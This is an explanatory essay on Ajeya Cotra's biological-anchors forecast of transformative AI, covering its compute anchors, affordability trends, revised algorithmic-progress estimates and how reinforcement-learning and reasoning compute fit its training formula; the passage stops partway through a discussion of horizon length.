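# The biological-anchors forecast of transformative AI and the shift to reinforcement-learning and inference compute

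## What the biological-anchors framework estimates

The biological-anchors framework is a method for forecasting when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system, using the human brain and its evolutionary history as reference points, and then estimates when somebody could afford that much. Ajeya Cotra (2020) set out the method in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft of more than 200 pages, while working at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI computing, judged in 2022 that the draft had probably had a major influence on AI safety researchers, although few people had read all of it.

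Cotra estimates only the cost of a training run. Since late 2024, though, AI developers have put much of their extra computing power into reinforcement learning and into letting models reason for longer when people use them. Whether her forecast can account for that spending depends on exactly what she counted.

### The terms

Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have decimals. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip or a brain works. Researchers write large totals in powers of ten, so 1e28 is a 1 followed by 28 zeros, and they call a factor of ten an order of magnitude. According to Cotra, the training run that used the most computation in 2019 was for AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the computer game StarCraft. It took about 1e23 FLOP and cost around $1 million.

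AlphaStar is a neural network. A network's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and what the network can do depends on their values. A language model is a network that takes in and puts out text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. Running an input through the network once to get an output, typically the next token, is called a forward pass. A forward pass typically takes between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter, so a bigger network uses more compute each time it runs.

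Training means adjusting a model's parameters to improve its outputs. Inference means running the trained model. Developers usually train in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of a very large body of data, such as text from the internet. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm uses the scores to update the parameters. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out long reasoning before it answers.

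In 2020, Cotra sketched how a company might automate its customer-service calls, in a process that includes most of these stages. The company would pretrain a model on internet text until it wrote sensible English, then train it further to predict what human agents had said in recorded calls. Customers or supervisors would then rate the model's own calls, and reinforcement learning would push it towards behaviour that earned high ratings. Running the trained model to answer calls is inference.

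Cotra also introduces her own unit, the subjective second, to compare models with people, since a model can run faster or slower than a person. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. A person reads about 3 to 4 words in that time. If a language model performs a thousand times as many FLOP/s as a brain but also processes 3,000 to 4,000 words a second, it uses about the same computation per subjective second as a person does.

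### One model and one training run

Cotra asks when an AI project will have access to enough computation to train a "transformative model", a single model that would bring about the transformation once many copies of it were running. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she pictured something like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but used everywhere and with abilities general enough to cause a change on that scale.

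To count as transformative, a model trained in 2020 would have to speed up economic growth about tenfold, so that the economy doubled by roughly 2024. Cotra saw two ways a model could do this. It might take over a wide range of jobs, so that large parts of the economy moved at the speed of machine workers. Or it might do the hardest parts of science and engineering, which would bring about some other growth-raising technology sooner. Either way, she thought the model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a human does, which no model could do in 2020.

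She used the single big model as a stand-in, without claiming that transformative AI would definitely take this form, and chose it partly because it is such a brute-force approach. If developers find a cheaper route, such as a collection of smaller specialised systems, they will presumably take it and get there sooner. The date at which someone can afford the giant training run is therefore roughly a latest date, or what Epoch AI calls a "soft upper bound". It is soft because regulation or some unforeseen bottleneck could still hold up a project that can afford the computation. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, recommends reading the method this way in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful.

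The framework measures computation rather than ideas or data partly for convenience, since computation has a standard unit, the FLOP, and ideas do not. The history of deep learning also supports the choice. Epoch AI recounts that many of the era's successful designs were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power to run them. Computation for AI had grown by a factor of about 10 billion since 2010, while one measure of algorithmic efficiency had improved 44-fold since 2012. Researchers had also found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the computation used to train a model and its performance. If those relationships hold, a forecast of computation can help predict capability.

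### The six anchors

No one has trained a transformative model, so Cotra had no direct evidence of how much computation it takes. She took the formation of the human brain as a guide, since the brain is the one working example of general intelligence. But the brain's "training" could mean a childhood or half a billion years of evolution, which involve enormously different amounts of computation. She therefore made several estimates, all assuming that developers use the architectures and algorithms of 2020, and weighted each by the probability that it describes the smallest amount of computation sufficient to train a transformative model.

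| Anchor | Yardstick | Median training requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to about age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A roughly brain-scale network; 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds of experience per data point | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | A model about as costly to run, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% |
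| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network; about 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network; about 12 days to 32 years per data point | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| More than all of these | None | No estimate | 10% |

Epoch AI's summary gives slightly different values for the neural-network anchors, with a median of 1e32 and a weight of 15% for the short horizon, and a median of 1e37 and a weight of 20% for the long horizon. The table's figures come from Cotra's own text.

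The lifetime anchor is the simplest calculation. Cotra multiplies her central estimate of the brain's computation, 1e15 FLOP/s, by the billion seconds (about 32 years) a person takes to reach peak productivity. The result is 1e24 FLOP, only ten times what AlphaStar used. She then adds three orders of magnitude, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, which brings the median to 1e27 FLOP. She does this mostly because machines need much more experience than people. GPT-3 went through roughly 100 human lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar through 10,000 lifetimes of StarCraft.

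The final step to 1e28 comes from an argument about markets. If 1e24 or 1e25 FLOP were enough, a training run costing roughly $10 million to $100 million would have produced a machine worth trillions. Plenty of companies could have paid for such a run, but none had. So Cotra ruled out every requirement below 1e23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 1e23 and 1e27, with smaller reductions for higher requirements. The correction removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon network's, and barely changed the others.

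She calculates the evolution anchor in a similar way. She supposes that the average ancestor had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, performing about 10,000 FLOP/s, and that about 1e21 such creatures were alive at any moment. Together they would have performed 1e25 FLOP every second, or 1e41 FLOP over the roughly 1e16 seconds that nervous systems have existed.

The neural-network anchors start instead from what the finished model would look like. Cotra assumes that it would use about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her figure for the brain, to allow for the shortcomings of 2020 architectures. The usual ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks then implies about 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Larger networks need more training data, and she extrapolates how much more from published results. The short, medium and long versions differ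 in effective horizon length, which is how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. She called it her biggest source of uncertainty, and it accounts for most of the seven orders of magnitude between 1e31 and 1e38.

The genome anchor keeps the same running speed and a horizon of 1 to 32 years, but cuts the number of parameters to 7.5e8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The rationale is that evolution only had to search through compact genomes that build large brains, rather than through all possible brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design anything so compact, since it would require cutting an ordinary network's parameter count by a factor of over a million. She thought the anchor was more plausible as a guide to how much of a network's training has to involve long-horizon experience.

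Cotra treated the long-horizon network as a cautious, "naive" default. It assumes a model somewhat larger than the brain, data needs that grow much as they do for existing models, and no shortcuts for teaching skills that take months to show results. She put the probability that this approach, or one that needs less compute, would work at 80%. She gave the medium horizon the largest single weight because she expected researchers to find some shortcuts, such as having people reward behaviour that tends to bring good results later.

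The 10% for "more than all of these" covers the possibility that even a training run as large as evolution would fail. Cotra could see a case for 25% but not for 50%, mainly because machines had already learned some of what animals evolved to do, such as recognising objects, with a tiny fraction of the compute. By her figures, AlphaStar's entire training used less compute than one second of evolutionary history, and by that comparison it should be no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

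She acknowledges that these are judgements. The biological anchors span 13 orders of magnitude, from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor. Where an estimate falls in that range depends mostly on one's beliefs about machine learning, above all about horizon length.

### When someone could afford it

Turning a training requirement into a date takes three more trends. Epoch AI sets out the values that Cotra chose:

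- Algorithmic progress. Better algorithms halve the computation required every 2 to 3 years or so (a pace that later measurements suggest was too slow), up to a limit that differs between anchors.
- Computing prices. The price of a given amount of computation halves about every 2.5 years, and the improvement levels off after six orders of magnitude.
- Willingness to spend. After 2025 the budget for the largest training run doubles every 2 years, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. She arrived at that ceiling by looking at megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

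The starting point for the budget, according to Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, was a $1 billion training run in 2025. Put together, the calculation for any year Y is

P(affordable by Y) = P( R / A(Y) ≤ D(Y) × S(Y) )

where R is the training requirement with 2020 algorithms, A(Y) is the factor by which algorithms have improved since 2020, D(Y) is how many FLOP a dollar buys, and S(Y) is how many dollars someone will spend on one training run. R is the mixture of all the anchors, which is why the answer is a probability and not a single year.

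As a rough example, suppose a dollar bought 1e17 FLOP in 2020, a figure that Cotra uses and calls optimistic. By 2045, after the price has halved ten times, a dollar buys about 1e20 FLOP. The budget would otherwise have passed $1 trillion by then, so the ceiling of 1% of American GDP applies. If GDP was $21 trillion in 2020 and grows by 3% a year, the ceiling in 2045 is about $440 billion, which buys some 4.5e31 FLOP. If better algorithms halve the compute requirement every 2.5 years, that is equivalent to about 4.5e34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, just enough for the medium-horizon network's median requirement of 3e34.

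By the same arithmetic, the short-horizon network becomes affordable around 2035. The long-horizon network becomes affordable no earlier than the late 2050s, and later still if algorithmic progress reaches its limit. Changing only the assumed horizon length can therefore move the date by more than twenty years.

Cotra's full model is less optimistic than this, in part because it assumes that progress in prices and algorithms levels off. It gives a probability of about 8% that the computation will be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability reaches 50% in 2052. She rounded her median for transformative AI itself to 2050. According to Epoch AI, she thought the model was probably too optimistic about the near term, because of unforeseen bottlenecks, and too pessimistic about the long term, because by then the field would probably have found approaches other than scaling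 up the methods of 2020.

The economic trends affect the forecast considerably, even when the anchors stay the same. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, answered questions close to some of Cotra's inputs. They expected the price of computation to halve only every 4.1 years and spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years. Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's model, left the anchors unchanged, and got a median of about 2090. The spending forecast made the biggest difference, but it proved too low. The superforecasters had predicted that the largest run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million. Actual spending had passed that by 2023, though it was still less than a tenth of the $1 billion that Cotra expected for 2025.

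By then Cotra had revised her own forecast in the other direction, moving her median in August 2022 from 2050 to about 2040. She put the probability of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her main reasons, given in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), were that a less capable system might count as transformative, that training on short horizons looked more promising than before, and that AI had advanced surprisingly fast. Regulation and the size of the investments required were still reasons to expect a later date.

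She also corrected her hardware prices. Her 2020 estimate used Nvidia's V100 chip, whose successor was 2 to 3 times more powerful. Large companies paid a third to a half of the rental prices she had used, and training runs were getting about half of a chip's theoretical speed rather than the third she had assumed. If these corrections are independent, together they make computation roughly 6 to 14 times cheaper. That factor of about ten is small compared with the gaps between the anchors, but it shifts the forecast by several years.

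Even 2040 is now a relatively late estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the framework with predicting that larger training runs would drive the AI boom, but finds its original date no longer plausible because most current estimates fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

### A price for training only

All four quantities in the inequality describe a training run: how much computation it takes, how far better algorithms reduce that, what the computation costs and how large the budget is. The computation needed to run the model, 1e16 FLOP per subjective second in the neural-network and genome anchors, enters the calculation only because a model that takes more computation to run also takes more to train. Cotra's definition of a transformative model involves many copies working throughout the economy, but the budget S(Y) does not include the cost of running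 them.

This may not matter much for reinforcement learning, which happens during training, so its FLOP can in principle count towards R. But the formula leaves out the computation that a reasoning model uses on each answer. It would give the same date for two models that each cost $1 billion to train, even if one cost a cent per task to run and the other cost $1,000.

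## Counting compute in 2020-algorithm terms

Each of Cotra's anchors gives the number of FLOP a developer would need to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. The unit lets a forecaster compare training runs from different years, much as constant dollars let economists compare prices, though nobody expects to train a transformative model with those algorithms. If developers in 2030 reach some level of performance with 1e30 FLOP, and 2020 methods would have needed 1e31, the later methods are ten times as efficient. A forecaster can account for that by dividing the 2020 requirement by ten or by counting each FLOP spent in 2030 as ten 2020-algorithm FLOP.

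The inequality in the previous section cuts the requirement, because it divides R by A(Y). Multiplying both sides by A(Y) gives the other version:

R ≤ A(Y) × D(Y) × S(Y)

The right-hand side is effective compute, which is physical FLOP multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year, here 2020. Both versions give the same date as long as the improvement appears on only one side.

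Researchers call the multiplier for a new method its compute-equivalent gain:

gain(s) = C_old(s) / C_new(s)

Here C_old(s) is the compute the old method needs to reach performance s, and C_new(s) is the compute the new method needs. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, for instance, a 2x gain means that a language model reaches the same loss, a measure of its prediction errors, with half the compute. The ratio can vary with the level of performance.

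The definition also needs a rule for which changes to the old method are allowed. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) imagine scaling up 2012 models until they match those of 2018. The old models get more compute, more parameters, enough extra data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Hernandez and Brown first considered asking what an elite 2012 team could have done with a huge computing budget, but nobody could observe that. The largest training runs used 300,000 times more physical compute in 2018 than in 2012. Under this rule, each FLOP was also 25 times more effective, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold.

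### From AlexNet to a yearly rate

Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from the same paper. For its main measurement, Hernandez and Brown retrained later networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and recorded how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the wave of interest in deep learning. AlexNet had the right label among its top five guesses 79.1% of the time. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less computation to match that, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the data and used half as many FLOP per pass. Over the seven years, the computation required halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7x a year. Chips following Moore's law would have improved 11-fold in that time.

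The 44-fold figure depends partly on chance. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its makers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Other tasks improved faster. In machine translation, the compute required fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. Hernandez and Brown suspected that 44 greatly understated progress, because their comparison starts with AlexNet and leaves out the advances that made it possible. In the board game Go, for example, they thought that scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing system, to the level of DeepMind's AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute.

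Cotra adjusted the rate in the opposite direction. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, she writes that she had done very little research on algorithmic trends and had spent less time on them than on any other main component of her model. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark like ImageNet, but nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative task, which might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She therefore lengthened the halving time to 3.5 years for the lifetime anchor, 3 years for the genome anchor and the short-horizon network, and 2 years for the others. She also capped the total improvement by 2100 at about two orders of magnitude for the lifetime anchor and the short-horizon network, and at as many as five for the evolution anchor.

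### The correction

A February 2026 Astral Codex Ten post attributes the lateness of Cotra's forecast to her estimate of algorithmic progress more than to any other input. She expected algorithms to improve by about 1.3x a year, but they improved by about 3.0x a year, according to Epoch AI's data. Physical compute in the largest training runs grew by 3.6x a year, so effective compute grew by 10.7x a year. The post says Cotra had expected effective compute to grow by 3.6x a year.

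That last number is doubtful. The post takes its comparison from John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), a report card on Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model, but Crox gives expected growth of about 2.5x a year and actual growth of about 12x. Cotra's own assumptions for the years after 2025 also give about 2.5x a year, if the computation required halves every 2.5 years. Either way, effective compute grew several times faster each year than forecast.

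Her choice of AlexNet as the benchmark contributed more to the shortfall than her decision to slow the AlexNet rate. Over five years, her slowed rate, which halves the required compute every 2.5 years, gives a 4-fold gain. The unadjusted AlexNet rate gives about 13-fold, and 3x a year gives 243-fold. Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task, on which researchers had already made the obvious improvements, while the hardest tasks still had plenty of room for improvement.

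The rate of 3x a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fits a statistical model to 230 language models, 103 of them transformers. The estimated gain over nine years is about 20,000-fold. The switch to the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, contributed a factor of about 7, or nearly two years' worth of progress.

The data covers only pretraining and ends in 2023. The estimate is often repeated but highly uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports a recalculation with updated data that gives a 95% interval of 1.5x to 64x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two other figures close to 3x, a guess of about 4x by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of 3x. But the 3x figure is based on the falling price of running models, so it does not independently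 confirm a rate for training.

### Faster estimates, and what they measure

Estimates that include newer models are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that never took the same test. Its main method gives 6x a year, with a 95% range of 2x to 50x. An alternative regression gives 20x, and a direct comparison of models with similar scores gives 10x, with individual results from 2x to 400x.

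*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in December 2025, gives an even higher figure. The post uses models released from 2023 to 2025 to track how the smallest amount of training compute used to reach each of a series of benchmark scores fell over time. It fell by a median of 16x a year and a weighted average of about 60x, with individual results from 2x to about 30,000x. The author's overall guess is 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. He also objects that Ho and colleagues' main method relies on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama family, to estimate how much extra compute improves a model when the algorithms stay the same.

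The word "catch-up" in the title matters because once one developer has built a model with some ability, others can use its outputs to train a smaller model, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, an earlier language model, with 3% of its training budget. But the first transformative model will have no transformative model to learn from. Cotra's A(Y) concerns the compute needed to reach a new level of performance, so a rate that includes distillation from stronger models will probably overstate A(Y). By the argument from Go, though, the rate could be too low, because the largest savings may come before anyone reaches the new level, and catch-up measurements cannot detect those savings.

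Epoch AI's newsletter reviews most of these figures and gives its author's best guess as 10x a year for all training compute, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He says he might give a different number on another day. He also finds 10x hard to reconcile with the changes developers have made. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which at 10x a year implies a million-fold gain, yet their designs are not very different.

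Better data could explain some of it. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend billions of dollars on data. Some of it could also come from methods that save a larger share of the compute in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained transformers and LSTMs, the previous standard design for language models, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

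Suppose the old method's loss, above the minimum any model can reach, falls in proportion to C^(−p), where C is compute, and the new method's falls in proportion to C^(−q), with q larger than p. Then the efficiency gain grows in proportion to C^(q/p − 1). Epoch AI reads gains of 6.3x at 1e15 FLOP and 26x at 3e16 FLOP from the experiments, so the gain grows about 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. Extending the curves to 1e23 FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold for all the changes between the LSTM and the modern transformer, or 2.23x a year. This is a long extrapolation, as no experiment used more than 1e18 FLOP.

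If Gundlach and colleagues are right, A depends on the size of the training run as well as the year, and someone who scales up quickly will measure rapid algorithmic progress even if nobody invents anything. Most of the gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers and from a better balance between data and parameters, known as Chinchilla scaling. The transformer dates from 2017, so it was already among the algorithms of 2020, Cotra's base year. Of the two changes, only Chinchilla scaling, from 2022, belongs in A(Y). A long-run average that includes the transformer may therefore overstate progress since 2020, unless better data has made up the difference.

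### Converting a 2025 training run

These differences compound quickly. Converting a 2025 training run of 5e26 FLOP to 2020 terms means multiplying it by the efficiency gain from five years of algorithmic progress.

| Gain per year | Basis | Gain, 2020–2025 | The run in 2020-algorithm FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | Efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, close to Cotra's assumption | 4 | 2e27 |
| 1.7x | Hernandez and Brown, unadjusted | 13 | 7e27 |
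| 2.2x | Gundlach and colleagues | 55 | 3e28 |
| 3x | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 243 | 1.2e29 |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues | 7,776 | 4e30 |
| 10x | Epoch AI's best guess | 100,000 | 5e31 |

At Cotra's approximate rate of algorithmic progress, the run falls short of the lifetime anchor's median of 1e28 FLOP by a factor of five. At 3x a year it exceeds that median by a factor of 12, and at 10x a year it also exceeds the short-horizon network's median of 1e31. Depending on the rate, the run's compute in 2020 terms varies by more than four orders of magnitude, which is more than the gap between the short-horizon and medium-horizon medians.

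The faster rates also conflict with Cotra's caps on algorithmic progress. She limited the lifetime anchor and the short-horizon network to about a hundredfold improvement over the whole century, and a trend of 3x a year reaches that limit by early 2024. Keeping the old caps in her spreadsheet would therefore remove most of the new rate's effect on these two anchors.

A high rate of algorithmic progress brings the forecast date forward, but a forecaster who adopts one should also move some probability from the lifetime anchor and the short-horizon network to the higher anchors. If developers had really used the equivalent of 5e31 FLOP by 2025, and no model had sped up economic growth tenfold, the low anchors would look less likely. Cotra made the same kind of argument in 2020, when she reduced the probability of requirements that companies could already have afforded.

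### Reasoning training as a gain or as a cost

Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason is a new method, so a forecaster can treat it as an algorithmic gain that lowers the compute requirement. It also uses purchased FLOP, so the forecaster can equally count it as extra compute supply.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) treats reasoning as an algorithmic gain. It fits an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then uses the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute a GPT model would need to match the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It divides that estimate by the training compute of GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built from. The gain was about 9x on GPQA diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Repeating the calculation with two sets of competition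 mathematics problems and with Anthropic's Claude models gave results between 1x and 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x.

Part of that gain comes from using more compute to answer each question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so the authors could separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking, and they found that the two contributed about equally. If the contributions multiply, each is worth roughly 3x. The comparison assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet differs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet only in its reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed. The gain also varies by task. About 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement, and on GeoBench, a test of guessing where a photograph was taken, reasoning models barely beat other models.

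A forecaster double counts by taking the gain from one method of accounting and the compute from the other. Suppose a developer uses 1e26 FLOP for pretraining and another 1e26 for reinforcement learning, and the model performs as well as one pretrained the old way with 1e27.

- Counting only pretraining as supply, the gain is 10 and effective compute is 1e26 × 10 = 1e27.
- Counting all training as supply, the gain is 5 and effective compute is 2e26 × 5 = 1e27.
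- Counting all training as supply but keeping the gain of 10 gives 2e27, which is twice the true figure.

The error is a factor of 1 + r, where r is the ratio of reinforcement-learning compute to pretraining compute. It was small for the first reasoning models, since Epoch AI thinks they used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built from. That makes the error a factor of less than 1.2. If reinforcement learning used nine times as much compute as pretraining, the error would be a factor of 10.

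A forecaster using yearly rates can also count the gain from reasoning twice. The 3x estimate uses pretraining data up to 2023, before reasoning models existed, so multiplying it by a separate gain of 10 for reasoning is at least consistent, and gives about 1.2e30 FLOP in 2020 terms for the 2025 run. But the benchmark-based estimates from Ho and colleagues and from MIRI already include some reasoning models, and the 10x best guess is meant to cover all post-training, so multiplying any of these by another 10 would double-count the improvement.

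How compute is counted also affects how far a measured trend can continue. If the supply side omits reinforcement-learning FLOP, a developer who spends ten times more on them will appear to have found a better algorithm. The trend in A(Y) will then include growth in spending, which Cotra's budget limit of 1% of GDP would eventually stop. MIRI's estimate is susceptible to this problem because it generally leaves out post-training compute. The author thinks post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of the models he considers, but names xAI's Grok 4 as one that used a lot.

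It is safer to count every training FLOP as supply and define A(Y) as the total compute the 2020 methods would need to reach a given performance, divided by the total the new method needs to reach it. Reinforcement learning compute then enters both the supply and the new method's total, so it isn't double-counted. The calculation still leaves out the compute spent on longer thinking after training, even though that thinking helped raise the scores used to measure the gain.

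### Whether a multiplier exists

A sceptic could object that no amount of 2020-style pretraining would ever produce the abilities of a reasoning model, in which case C_old(s) and the gain are both undefined. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made a broader version of this objection to Cotra's method. As Astral Codex Ten summarises it, he expected a paradigm change that nobody could express as "algorithmic progress", just as no amount of money would have bought an aeroplane in 1900.

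The mathematics of Epoch AI's method gives the sceptic some support. On an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%, the compute needed for a score s (written as a fraction) is

log C = a + b × ln( s / (1 − s) )

where a and b are constants fitted to the older models. Going from 90% to 99% takes as many extra orders of magnitude as going from 50% to about 92%, and a perfect score would take infinite compute. If the old method levels off below the new model's score, no amount of compute will match it. Epoch AI concedes that a very large gain may refer to a "purely fictional" pretraining run, since there is not enough text for one many orders of magnitude larger than today's. Machine-written text might fill the gap but would probably change the curve. Hernandez and Brown had foreseen the problem in 2020. Some comparisons, they wrote, give an astronomical number without much meaning, and they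 recommended looking at the whole curve of performance against compute instead.

One reply is that the unit was always hypothetical. Nobody could have done a 1e41 FLOP training run in 2020 either, and Hernandez and Brown, in their rule for scaling up an old model, assume it has the extra data it needs. The definition then works despite the shortage of text, but this does not help where the old method levels off, and nobody can check the number.

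The measurements are a better reply, at least for early reasoning models. Their scores could still be reached on the older curve, and the central estimate of 10x is small compared with the 13 orders of magnitude between Cotra's lowest and highest anchors. Astral Codex Ten likewise describes the arrival of reasoning models as too small a change to count as Yudkowsky's new paradigm. But a 10x gain on science questions in 2024 is weak evidence of the gain for a transformative model, which is the gain the framework needs. That gain could be far larger if the benefit of reasoning training grows with scale.

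The objection also uses the wrong baseline. Reinforcement learning was already available in 2020, and DeepMind had used it to train AlphaStar. That same year, Cotra suggested improving code-writing models by rewarding them when their code ran without errors or passed its tests, which is close to how developers now train reasoning models. The relevant C_old(s) is the compute needed by the best method available in 2020, whether or not pretraining alone would have been enough. Against that baseline, the gain from reasoning training might be well below 10x.

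How far below depends on why nobody had made reasoning training work by then. Epoch AI suggests that it would plausibly have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2 and became valuable only with models at the scale of GPT-4 or larger. If so, developers were held back more by the size of their models than by not having the idea, and the training requirement R should always have included some of the FLOP they now spend on reinforcement learning.

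## How reinforcement learning fits the training formula

Cotra used one formula for the genome anchor and the three neural-network anchors:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

These four anchors carry 75% of her weight, so if the framework has a place for reinforcement-learning FLOP, it is mainly in this formula.

### The terms of the formula

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second. P is its number of parameters, and K·P^α is the number of data points needed to train it. Cotra sets K at about 1700 and α at about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many data points. The larger model also performs ten times as much computation per subjective second, so training it takes about 63 times as much computation.

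H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in each data point. For a model that learns to predict text, a data point is roughly one token, because training scores each prediction immediately. For a model that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, Epoch AI suggests a horizon the length of the sentence. If a game's only feedback is a win or a loss at the end, the data point might be the whole game.

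Cotra works through an example with a video game. She wanted to know what it would cost to train a model that could learn an unfamiliar game as quickly as a person. People need hours of play for that, so she assumed a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds. She guessed that the model would have to be larger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, and gave it 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. The formula then gives

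data points = 1700 × (3e9)^0.8 ≈ 6.5e10

training FLOP = 1e11 × 3,600 × 6.5e10 ≈ 2e25

Cotra's written calculation mistakenly uses 1e11 as the parameter count, which would give about 4e26 FLOP. The 2e25 FLOP she reports requires a parameter count of 3e9. At her price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, the run would have cost $200 million, and she wasn't surprised that nobody had paid that much for a skill with so little commercial value.

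The experience would also be hard to obtain. At an hour each, 6.5e10 data points amount to more than seven million years of play. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a blog post by the AI Futures Project (the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario), notes that no developer could have a model beat a billion video games, partly because that many don't exist.

The neural-network anchors use the same formula with F at 1e16 and P at 3e14. These values give 6.5e14 data points, so each subjective second of horizon adds about 6.5e30 FLOP of training compute. A horizon of 32 seconds, the middle of Cotra's short range, gives 2e32 FLOP, and a horizon of one year gives 2e38. Her published medians of 1e31 and 1e38 are somewhat lower because she combined whole probability distributions rather than single values.

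The exponent matters too, though less. Epoch AI's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* notes that the most careful measurement for language models, the Chinchilla study, found that data should grow in proportion to parameters, which makes α equal to 1. In an extrapolation from a model of 3e9 parameters to one of 3e14, raising α to 1 would make the larger model's data requirement ten times higher.

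### What determines the horizon

The horizon is short if a few words are enough to tell whether a small change to the model helped, and long if the model has to run a company for a year first.

The time it takes for an action to have consequences is only one influence. AI Futures Project quotes Cotra's list of others, which includes how rarely the true score arrives, how noisy or biased any substitute for it is, how much luck affects the outcome, and whether some rare inputs matter a great deal. She expected reinforcement learning to have longer horizons than text prediction in general, with a lot of variation within each. (The "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR reports is something else, the length of task that a model can complete.)

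Hilton, Tang and Schulman tested whether the formula has the right shape for reinforcement learning in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023). They trained networks of many sizes on simple video games, a one-on-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and a toy task in which the network labels handwritten digits. Game scores do not necessarily rise smoothly with compute, so they rated each network by the least compute any network of its type had needed to reach the same score.

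Measured this way, performance followed a power law in model size and amount of experience, much as it does for language models. The best model size for a given compute budget grew as the budget raised to a power between 0.4 and 0.8. Cotra's formula implies 1/(1 + α), or about 0.56, which is within that range. Hilton and colleagues warn against taking their exact exponents literally, since they could not tune every run. The amount of experience that a model of a given size needed varied far more across tasks. To use compute efficiently, a network had to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 than on the digits.

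They used the digits to isolate the effect of the horizon. The network earned a point as soon as it labelled a digit correctly, so nothing about the task required looking ahead. The experimenters then made the training algorithm spread the credit for each point over roughly the last h decisions, with h between 1 and 256. The longer the horizon, the harder it was for the algorithm to work out which decision had earned the point. The number of attempts it took to reach 99% accuracy came close to a straight line,

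attempts = a + b × h

where a is the experience the task would need even with perfect credit assignment and b is the extra experience for each step of horizon. The fit was worse for short horizons and large networks.

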